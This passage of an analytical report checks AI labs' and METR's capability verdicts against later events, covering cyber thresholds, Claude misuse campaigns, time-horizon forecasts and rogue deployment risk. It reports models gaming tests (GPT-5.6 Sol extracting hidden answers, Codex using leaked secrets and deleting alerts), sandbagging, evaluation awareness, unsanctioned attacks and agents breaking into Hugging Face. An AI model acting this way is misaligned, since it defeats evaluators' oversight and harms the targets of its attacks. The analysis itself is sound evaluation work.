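If the agents' model had a below-Critical verdict, that verdict is harder to judge, and the break-in does not settle it. One route to Critical requires working attacks on many hardened critical systems, which a break-in at a single company cannot demonstrate. The other requires a model to devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Agents that choose their own target come closer to this, but whether the break-in qualifies depends on how well protected the affected systems were and how original the attack was. Hundreds of agents that share discoveries may also achieve things that OpenAI's browser tests would not have elicited, even though those tests ran many lines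 of investigation at once.

The break-in bears more directly on another conclusion in the GPT-5.5 system card, where OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had the harmful tendencies or long-range autonomy needed to cause trouble inside the company, such as by copying itself out or sabotaging research. OpenAI based this on substitute tests and on how the model lost track of its goals in everyday use. The conclusion was probably wrong when made if GPT-5.5 was among the models that attacked Hugging Face, and was out of date within a few months if only later models took part.

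OpenAI had seen a mild form of the behaviour in February. In tests on Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex twice used secrets that the test's logging system had exposed by mistake. In one scenario it also deleted the alerts it had set off. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model kept trying similar things without success. OpenAI reported these episodes as evidence of skill, and they were also early evidence that a model would use whatever it could reach in a test, including things the designers had not meant to be part of the exercise.

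AISI has since tested this inclination separately in simulations. Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. These rates count completed attacks, so a more capable model would have a higher rate even if it tried no more often. To separate inclination from skill, a tester could count attempts as well as successes, and measure how often each model succeeds when told to carry out the same attack.

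A model can also distort a capability test by holding back on purpose. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. GPT-5.5 didn't hold back in any of Apollo's tests, but in 52% of samples from one test it showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. These results make a low score weaker evidence of inability than it would be for an ordinary program, though they don't show that any model held back on OpenAI's hacking tests.

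Containment is the last part of the explanation for July. Testers need dangerous tools and permissive settings to find a model's limits, and both make a weak barrier around the test more serious. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. AISI published an incident report about unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its own routine cyber tests, and on 1 October it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

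### Fast progress or late recognition?

There is a good case that OpenAI tracked fast progress honestly. In November and December it predicted that a model would soon cross the High threshold, and it treated one as High 79 days after the first prediction. It kept adding harder scenarios, as its advisory group had asked. It also published outside results that disagreed with its own, including Irregular's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex was hardly better than its predecessors.

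The February classification of GPT-5.3-Codex as High may have been slightly early. The model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks and did not complete AISI's network. The outside evidence for High became strong only with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also partly re-tested its November verdict. In February, it added four scenarios and ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on them, and the model failed all four. This supports the verdict, though OpenAI ran the test itself and gave the model only 16 attempts at each scenario.

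The argument that OpenAI recognized High capability late starts with the standard it applied in 2025. Under its framework, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI instead looked for all three skills it had identified in past attacks, and wrote that even occasional mistakes were incompatible with High. People carried out those attacks, and human time is expensive, but an attacker with a cheap model can often try again. A model that succeeds 87% of the time may therefore remove much the same bottleneck as one that succeeds 90% of the time.

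OpenAI reasonably answered that failed attempts can alert defenders and limit how far an attack spreads. But this applies more to attacks on a live, monitored network than to finding flaws in software, which an attacker can study in private for as long as necessary. In December, GPT-5.2-Codex was already averaging about 80% on Irregular's challenges in finding such flaws. OpenAI could have used the precautionary argument then that it used seven weeks later.

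The evidence suggests that OpenAI's verdicts on the High threshold honestly tracked its models' cyber capability, but perhaps one model late. The verdicts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex are best classed as overtaken, because no later test has shown that either model had the capability. The December verdict, on GPT-5.2-Codex, is the weaker one because it depended heavily on requiring consistent performance, which the framework's definition of High doesn't require.

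The evidence that OpenAI recognised a capability too late is stronger for the summer of 2026. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, so a developer has to recognise the capability before training is complete. OpenAI published its conclusion about Astra within a day of reaching it, but the model already existed by then, and less capable agents that OpenAI believed it had contained had already attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August the company wrote that the two developments had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment at all stages of training.

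Outsiders could still test the later below-Critical verdicts. OpenAI could rerun GPT-5.6 Sol on the same browser targets, with hundreds of agents allowed to share what they find, inside a properly sealed environment. If the agents produced a complete attack, and the verdict on Sol covered agents working together, then the verdict was wrong when OpenAI made it. OpenAI's phrase "under the conditions tested" doesn't make clear whether the verdict covered them.

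## Attacks that used Claude, set against Anthropic's cyber verdicts

OpenAI could compare its hacking results with written definitions of High and Critical. Anthropic had no such definition for cyberattacks in 2025, but still said its Claude models posed no catastrophic cyber risk. That year an extortionist and a group of spies used Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's accounts of these attacks cast serious doubt on its earlier statements about how independently its models could work. They can't show whether its broader conclusion about catastrophic risk was wrong, because the company never said how much damage would count as catastrophic.

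### What Anthropic wrote

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic named sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but added that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the category from version 3.0 without having settled the threshold or the safeguards.

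Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It wrote in their *System Card* (2025) that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It based this conclusion on several sets of hacking exercises, giving a model up to 30 attempts at each one. Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 exercises on web applications and two of four on networks of several machines. Anthropic usually printed a threshold beside the score for its biology and AI research tests, but it printed none for the hacking tests, so a reader can't tell what score would have changed the conclusion.

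The word "catastrophically" was no clearer. Anthropic counted ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, among "sub-catastrophic" risks. But one of the two main dangers it watched for was a large increase in small attacks by unskilled criminals, and it didn't say how many of these would add up to a catastrophe.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed on 29 September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* called the model "very unlikely to enable catastrophic cyber operations". On five simulated networks, none of the models Anthropic tested had managed to steal anything important. Anthropic took this as a sign of a critical gap in Sonnet 4.5's ability to run mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish. Feedback from expert testers likewise suggested that the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations".

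Anthropic warned in the same chapter that larger budgets, better scaffolds and repeated attempts might reveal abilities its tests had missed. This could have applied to its network tests, where Anthropic gave the models an ordinary command line without the specialised attack software it had used with Opus 4 in May.

### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how a criminal the company calls GTG-2002 stole organisations' data and threatened to release it unless they paid. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a spying operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002.

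| | GTG-2002, extortion | GTG-1002, espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude product | Claude Code, model version not given | Claude Code, model version not given |
| Work done by Claude | No figure given | 80–90% of tactical work |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions | About 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and other financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies |
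| Successes | Data stolen from several victims, with ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000 | A handful of confirmed break-ins |
| Errors Anthropic admitted | None reported | Exaggerated findings, invented data and login details that didn't work |

A verdict applies to a particular model, so the missing version numbers are a serious gap. The dates narrow down which models the attackers could have used. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating it and banning its accounts, all before Sonnet 4.5 came out, so the spies must have used an earlier model. Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the extortion campaign in June, when Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were new but customers could still use older models.

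In the full report, the 80–90% figure is Claude's share of the tactical work. In a shorter public account, Anthropic presented it as Claude's share of the whole campaign, which is a larger claim because people chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. People also made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack.

Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the effort from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't say what unit of work it was counting. The unit can't have been time alone. Anthropic put the human share at 10–20%, but in one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, or about 1% to 14% of the total time.

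The company's descriptions of the extortion campaign are harder to reconcile. In August, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told *The Verge* that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that people had been "very much in the loop" in the same campaign. Both statements could be true if Claude carried out every step while a person told it what to do next, but they leave very different impressions of how much the criminal contributed.

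### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers were sceptical of the November report, and many of their doubts concerned how much Claude had done on its own. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered the dispute. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". Others suspected that the report was a marketing exercise.

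Tentler's objection is reasonable but not decisive. Ordinary users often run into refusals and mistakes, but a well-resourced group can keep trying until something works. Anthropic also reported that most of the spies' attempts produced no confirmed break-in and that they had to check Claude's results because it reported false findings.

Kevin Beaumont, another security expert, complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* quotes his view that defenders probably didn't need to change anything, since the group had relied on open-source tools that existing systems could detect. Even if he is right about defence, an attacker who runs familiar tools against many targets at once can still do a lot of damage. His complaint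 about the missing evidence is more serious, because without that evidence outsiders can't confirm who the victims were, let alone how much of the work Claude did.

Anthropic had incentives both to dramatize the story and to play it down. A dramatic story drew attention to how capable its product was, but the new report also cast doubt on the reassuring description of Sonnet 4.5 that the company had published only six weeks earlier.

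### Do the attacks contradict the verdicts?

Of Anthropic's claims about Claude's cyber abilities, the attacks come closest to contradicting the one about autonomy. In September, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to run mostly autonomous attacks. In November, it reported that an earlier Claude model had worked "largely autonomously" in real attacks. Sonnet 4.5 roughly matched or beat earlier Claude models on almost every hacking test, so it could presumably have done the same work.

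Anthropic's claim about autonomy was probably wrong when made, though some doubt remains because nobody has named the model and the only account of what it did comes from Anthropic. Anthropic could answer that people still picked the targets, approved the important steps and caught false findings, but the claim was about *mostly* autonomous attacks, which can include some human decisions. It could also answer that the spies had built a framework around Claude that its own tests lacked. But Anthropic had listed state-backed groups among the attackers it was watching for, so its verdict should have covered a framework that such a group could build.

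Anthropic had known about the campaign for around two weeks when Sonnet 4.5 came out, but the system card's chapter on hacking doesn't mention it. The people who wrote the chapter may not have heard about the investigation, or may have thought the campaign didn't qualify as mostly autonomous.

The claims about catastrophe are unresolved and depend almost entirely on how catastrophe is defined. California's AI safety law, for example, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic estimated that an average attack costs a large company from millions to tens of millions of dollars. If each of the 17 extortion victims lost $10 million, the total would be $170 million, and the criminal would have needed about 100 victims to reach $1 billion. By this standard, the extortion campaign doesn't contradict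 Anthropic's verdict.

In the May system card, Anthropic used "ASL-3" informally for a model that could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones work on a larger scale, though it had never promised to do anything when a model reached that level. In August, it reported that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would previously have taken years of training. If that was substantial help, and if they used Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, at least one of those models had reached the informal level.

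### Two reports from 2026

In May 2026, Google reported that attackers had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and had prepared it for real use. Three months earlier, Anthropic had removed from its policy a category of dangers that included novel exploits of this kind. The discovery is hard to compare with any particular verdict, because someone who finds a finished exploit doesn't have the conversation that produced it. Only the company that ran the model has that record, and if the attackers ran a model with public weights on their own computers, there may be no record.

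In September 2026, Anthropic published *Countering misuse of AI*, which reported biological misuse the company had blocked. A blocked attempt shows that someone tried and that a safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have helped that person succeed.

Anthropic had also issued no lower-level verdict that the blocked misuse could contradict. Since Opus 4, it has treated its strongest models as possibly able to help people with basic training make biological weapons. In April 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 was below the next level, which concerned novel weapons. But according to Anterola and colleagues, it conceded that "many models already" gave the significant help that the threshold described, if read literally. Anthropic thought the literal reading missed the risk it had in mind, and it expected to change the wording. A written threshold can therefore be nearly as hard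 to check as a missing one if its author doesn't mean it literally.

### Limits of misuse reports

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because the activity lasted so long. It might have missed a group that attacked two targets and stopped. Anthropic also sees only activity on its own service, so it would miss any part of an attack that used another company's model.

The number of reported cases is a poor measure of how common misuse is. Anthropic's August 2025 report contained ten case studies. A public library of malware research files the September 2026 report under more than 30 of the company's labels for attackers. Misuse may have grown that much, but better detection, more customers or a new way of labelling attackers could also explain the increase.

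A developer that reports misuse of its own model is supplying evidence about its own verdict. It holds the logs and decides which cases to publish and how to describe them. Its reports can also contain honest mistakes. Anthropic corrected its shorter account of GTG-1002 a day after publishing it. The account had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second. An outside investigator with access to the logs could have checked such figures before publication.

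Real attacks also have no control group. GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally organised, and might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, though perhaps more slowly. Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups could "now potentially" mount attacks on this scale, but it was extrapolating from a skilled group. The extortion campaign provides a little more evidence about uplift, since one person attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, but nobody knows how many that person could have attacked without Claude.

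A lack of reports is even harder to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and that a capable model would lead to a published misuse report within six months 30% of the time. If six months pass with no report, the probability that the model has the capability becomes

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

Six months without a report would barely change the reader's mind. But if a capable model led to a report 90% of the time, the same six months would reduce the probability that the model is capable to about 9%. Nobody has measured how often a capable model leads to a report, but the rate is presumably lower for spies, who work hard to stay hidden, than for extortionists, who have to contact their victims.

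### A threshold for GPT-5.5 and none for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold mattered more in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, which required safeguards. Anterola and colleagues argue that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5 and also met OpenAI's definition of High, yet Anthropic's policy required nothing. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive security work because of its hacking ability, but it made that choice outside its policy.

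Anterola and colleagues' evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. They report that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. But the AISI results in OpenAI's system card, which they cite for GPT-5.5, show 1 completion in 10. The 6 in 10 is AISI's May figure for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The April version completed it in 3 of 10.

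On AISI's figures, the April comparison is 3 completions against 1. If the two models were equally good and made four completions between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. Even 6 against 2 would come up about one time in six. Both models also completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview's results on this network therefore don't establish a large lead, though it may well have been better at hacking. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put it about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits.

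Their policy argument depends only on the weaker claim that both models sometimes completed the attack, which no model from before 2026 had done. They propose that every company bring in stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on the network is distinguishable from zero in tests with a budget of 100 million tokens and a scaffold and number of attempts fixed in advance. Both models would have met this condition. OpenAI uses a different threshold, and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High although the model never completed the network.

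The rule that Anterola and colleagues propose would let a single lucky run trigger the safeguards, although they meant to prevent this. It requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, which happens whenever a model succeeds even once. For 1 completion in 10 attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%.

A stricter rule could require the lower end to exceed 5%, which takes at least 3 completions in 10. The April version of Mythos Preview would have just met this requirement, with 3, and GPT-5.5 would have missed it whether it had 1 completion or 2. Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly because any other number is harder to defend.

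## METR's six-month forecasts of low risk

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is much easier to check than Anthropic's cyber verdicts, because it contains a number and a date. METR concluded that the models OpenAI might develop over the next six months would pose little risk of two kinds. It calculated that by April 2026, if past trends held, those models would have at most an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 13 hours 25 minutes.

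None of the OpenAI models that METR measured in that period came close to this limit. But METR changed its tests partway through, and it published no figure for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April.

### What a time horizon measures

The limit of 13 hours 25 minutes is a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. In November 2025 METR was using 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had timed skilled people on most of them. METR runs a model on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

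One of the time-horizon method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), described the horizon as the amount of human labour a model can replace half the time, and complained that readers often overstate its precision. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

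If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes for 50% success and about 30 minutes for 80%, which makes *β* about 0.82. The formula then gives the model a 29% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so a model may still complete tasks well beyond its 50% horizon.

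These percentages are averages over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. At roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From 2 h 42 min to 13 h 25 min

METR had made a similar forecast in its GPT-5 report, which found that "incremental" development beyond that model was very unlikely to create either of the dangers METR was studying. METR defined incremental as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. Fast progress couldn't have refuted this forecast, because a larger improvement would have fallen outside the definition. METR recognised this circularity and in November switched to forecasting over a period of calendar time.

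The new calculation started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which had a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. METR then used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from its own test data and redoing the calculation on each. The horizons for OpenAI's past models varied somewhat between samples, so the growth rate and the starting point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max varied too.

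METR also moved the starting point 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release, which added two months of growth to every projection. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one projection in forty exceeded. For April 2026, that value was 13 hours 25 minutes.

METR's limit was cautious compared with a simpler calculation. With the 60-day shift, the projection covers about seven months of growth. If horizons double every seven months, their average rate since 2019, 2 hours 42 minutes becomes about five and a half hours. If they double every four months, the faster rate METR had seen more recently, it becomes about nine hours. METR's limit is higher than both results because it also allows for the original measurement being too low.

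The one-in-forty chance that an OpenAI model would exceed the limit accounts for uncertainty about the test results and the past growth rate, but not for breakthroughs in algorithms or unusually large increases in computing power, which METR said it could not rule out. METR also thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as the more conservative limit in its argument about risk.

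### From a time horizon to "low risk"

Because a time horizon does not measure risk, METR had to argue that models with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak to pose either of two dangers: making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run, keep them, and avoid being shut down.

METR thought a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation of engineering. In at least some areas, reviewing and correcting a model's code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would have taken to write it. If checking takes 15% of the original time, even a model that writes code instantly can speed up the work by a factor of at most about 6.7. People could skip the checks only if the model were very reliable. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so models would still fail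 more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

Rogue replication would require a different kind of reliability, because police and fraud investigators would be trying to stop the AI. METR also relied on its experience that agents do worse in practice than on tests. Agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine. In early 2025, METR found little or no productivity benefit when experienced open-source developers used AI. These findings were good evidence about the agents of the time, but the gap between tests and practice could shrink within six months.

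METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify but assumed were true. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or trained the model directly to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it had shared any elicitation method known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results.

METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything about unreleased models. OpenAI then supplied confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. Outsiders can't check that information. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

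The projection also depended on how METR scored the tests. METR found that the model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs and counted those runs as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes, or to 5 hours 15 minutes if METR had also removed seven faulty tasks. METR thought even this was far from concerning. But if every projection rose in proportion, the limit for April would be about 26 hours, above the 20 hours METR used in its risk argument. The 26-hour figure relies on a deliberately generous reading of the scores, since METR looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures.

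### OpenAI's models up to April 2026

METR's later measurements of OpenAI models support the forecast, but a change in the tests makes them hard to compare with it directly.

| Model | Released | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min on the old tasks, almost 4 h on the new ones |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 h |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 6 h |
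| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | None published by September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 h |

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. The forecast was for horizons measured on the old suite, but most of the later measurements use the new one.

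METR's first measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the new tasks was about 1.46 times the original, which gives a rough way to convert between the two. Multiplying the forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes by 1.46 gives about 19 and a half hours.

METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too flat and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long (METR, 2026). The correction in March reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the limit is equivalent to between 16 and 20 hours on the new tasks. OpenAI's measured models were well below that.

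GPT-5.4 stays below the limit even if cheating counts as success. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item by Smith, gives its horizon in that case as 13 hours, though this figure needs confirmation from a better source.

The lack of a published horizon for GPT-5.5 is a more serious gap. METR warns that its published horizons aren't a complete record, because it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it can stand behind. A model too capable for the tests is more likely both to lack a published estimate and to have exceeded the forecast, so the missing figure isn't evidence that the forecast was right.

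Even in November, METR's tests could barely have shown that a model had passed the limit. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. That horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The larger suite could measure longer horizons, but it had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

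The numerical forecast is upheld for the OpenAI models that METR measured, and unresolved for GPT-5.5 and for whatever OpenAI had not yet released.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but this doesn't contradict METR's forecast, which covered only what OpenAI could build by April. METR took its growth rates from OpenAI's past models and relied on assurances about OpenAI's practices.

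The Claude results do test the trend METR assumed. Leading developers use broadly similar methods, so if a competitor far exceeded the limit, OpenAI could plausibly have done so too. METR's calculation would then have understated how fast a leading developer could improve, even if OpenAI stayed below the limit.

Claude Opus 4.6 is weak evidence of this. Its estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimate also fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. Most of that drop came from only five tasks, the RE-Bench tasks in AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores seemed legitimate.

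Errors in the estimated task lengths probably made Opus 4.6's horizon too long as well. METR's analysis suggested that correcting these errors could reduce the horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of the size of the reduction.

Mythos Preview is stronger evidence. Its time horizon of 16 hours exceeds the original limit but is at the bottom of the converted range of 16 to 20 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it isn't clear whether Mythos Preview exceeded the converted limit.

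Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by April. At that rate, Anthropic's best horizon doubled in less than three months. The average doubling time since 2019 is seven months, but METR had estimated 89 days for models released since 2024. Mythos Preview therefore looks like a continuation of the recent trend, and a forecaster who relied on the seven-month average would have expected a much shorter horizon.

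METR's forecast was also ambiguous, because it applied only if trends held and METR didn't say how large an improvement would count as breaking the trend. If OpenAI had released a model with a 25-hour horizon in March, one reader could have said that the forecast had failed, and another that its condition had not been met. METR could have avoided this by naming the events that would cancel the forecast, such as a specific increase in training compute.

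### Unreleased models in February and March 2026

METR's limit also applied to models that OpenAI was using internally. METR tested such models between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal systems. METR describes the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) but avoids inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities. The report's summary gives no time horizon for OpenAI's internal model that a reader could compare with the forecast.

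METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June adds that agents completed some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. These were projects where progress was easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws. The agents were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgment or stealth.

In November, METR listed examples of tasks longer than 20 hours that OpenAI's agents would probably still fail more than half the time. One was rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. This resembles MirrorCode, a test METR built with the research group Epoch AI, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. By mid-2026, agents could do MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. The example may therefore have been a poor choice, but the result doesn't refute the forecast, because METR didn't say which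 company's agents succeeded and the forecast concerned an average over many kinds of software task.

The risk report focused on "rogue deployments", sets of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

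This supports the November verdict on rogue replication, since an agent that can't withstand its own developer is unlikely to survive for long against the police. But a small rogue deployment is easier than rogue replication, and METR now considered it plausible. METR also expected robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so an assessment of agents from March could be out of date by the summer.

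METR had more freedom in this project than in its November report because the companies had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact their own information, or withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Because METR was checking its own earlier forecast, the report is weaker confirmation than one from another evaluator would be.

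METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared. The newest risk assessment in METR's *Featured Research* is its August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 November, METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but it covers public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

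### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had run with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

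| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | Over 270 h | Not given |

None of these methods measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may penalize Sol on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

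The same scoring choice had changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by a factor of about 1.4, but it changed Sol's by a factor of at least 24. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the usual method put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion is plausible because full automation of AI research is a very demanding standard. But a past trend is poor evidence that a new model hasn't broken it, and outsiders can't tell how much cheating affected the other scores.

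A better measurement would need tasks without these loopholes. Clearer rules might help, because METR thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The tasks may also need to be longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher guesses that agents will reach a horizon of over 100 hours on METR's kind of software tasks by the end of 2026, and doubts that colleagues can build tasks long enough to measure it.

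Sol's cheating was easy to see, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious misbehaviour. But METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to evade detection. Undetected cheating could produce a single, precise time horizon that was badly wrong.

The uncertainty about Sol also affects the November forecast. METR had assumed that OpenAI might have a model internally 60 days before releasing one of similar ability. Sixty days before METR's 26 June report on Sol was 27 April, just inside the forecast period. If OpenAI had a model like Sol by then, that model's horizon was below METR's limit under the usual scoring method and far above it under the other two.

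## Anthropic's verdicts on AI speeding up AI research

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic repeatedly concluded that its Claude models had not reached the danger threshold for speeding up AI research. Like METR, which could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic had a measurement problem. Its tests of research skill had become too easy, so it relied increasingly on employees' opinions and on how quickly its models were improving.

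In a November study of Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up. Whether the latest verdict was wrong depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused and how long a speed-up must last to count.

### The threshold before and after the rewrite

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one was automating an entry-level researcher's job. The higher one was "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

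Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the gap between the two thresholds was very wide. He argued that a model just above the lower threshold could speed up research a great deal because it would be fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks. Yet the same level of security had to be enough until a model reached the higher threshold.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's rewritten policy has a single threshold, which AI can meet by replacing the company's research staff or by plausibly accounting for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic still calls the doubling "dramatic acceleration" and counts only a sustained speed-up attributable to AI.

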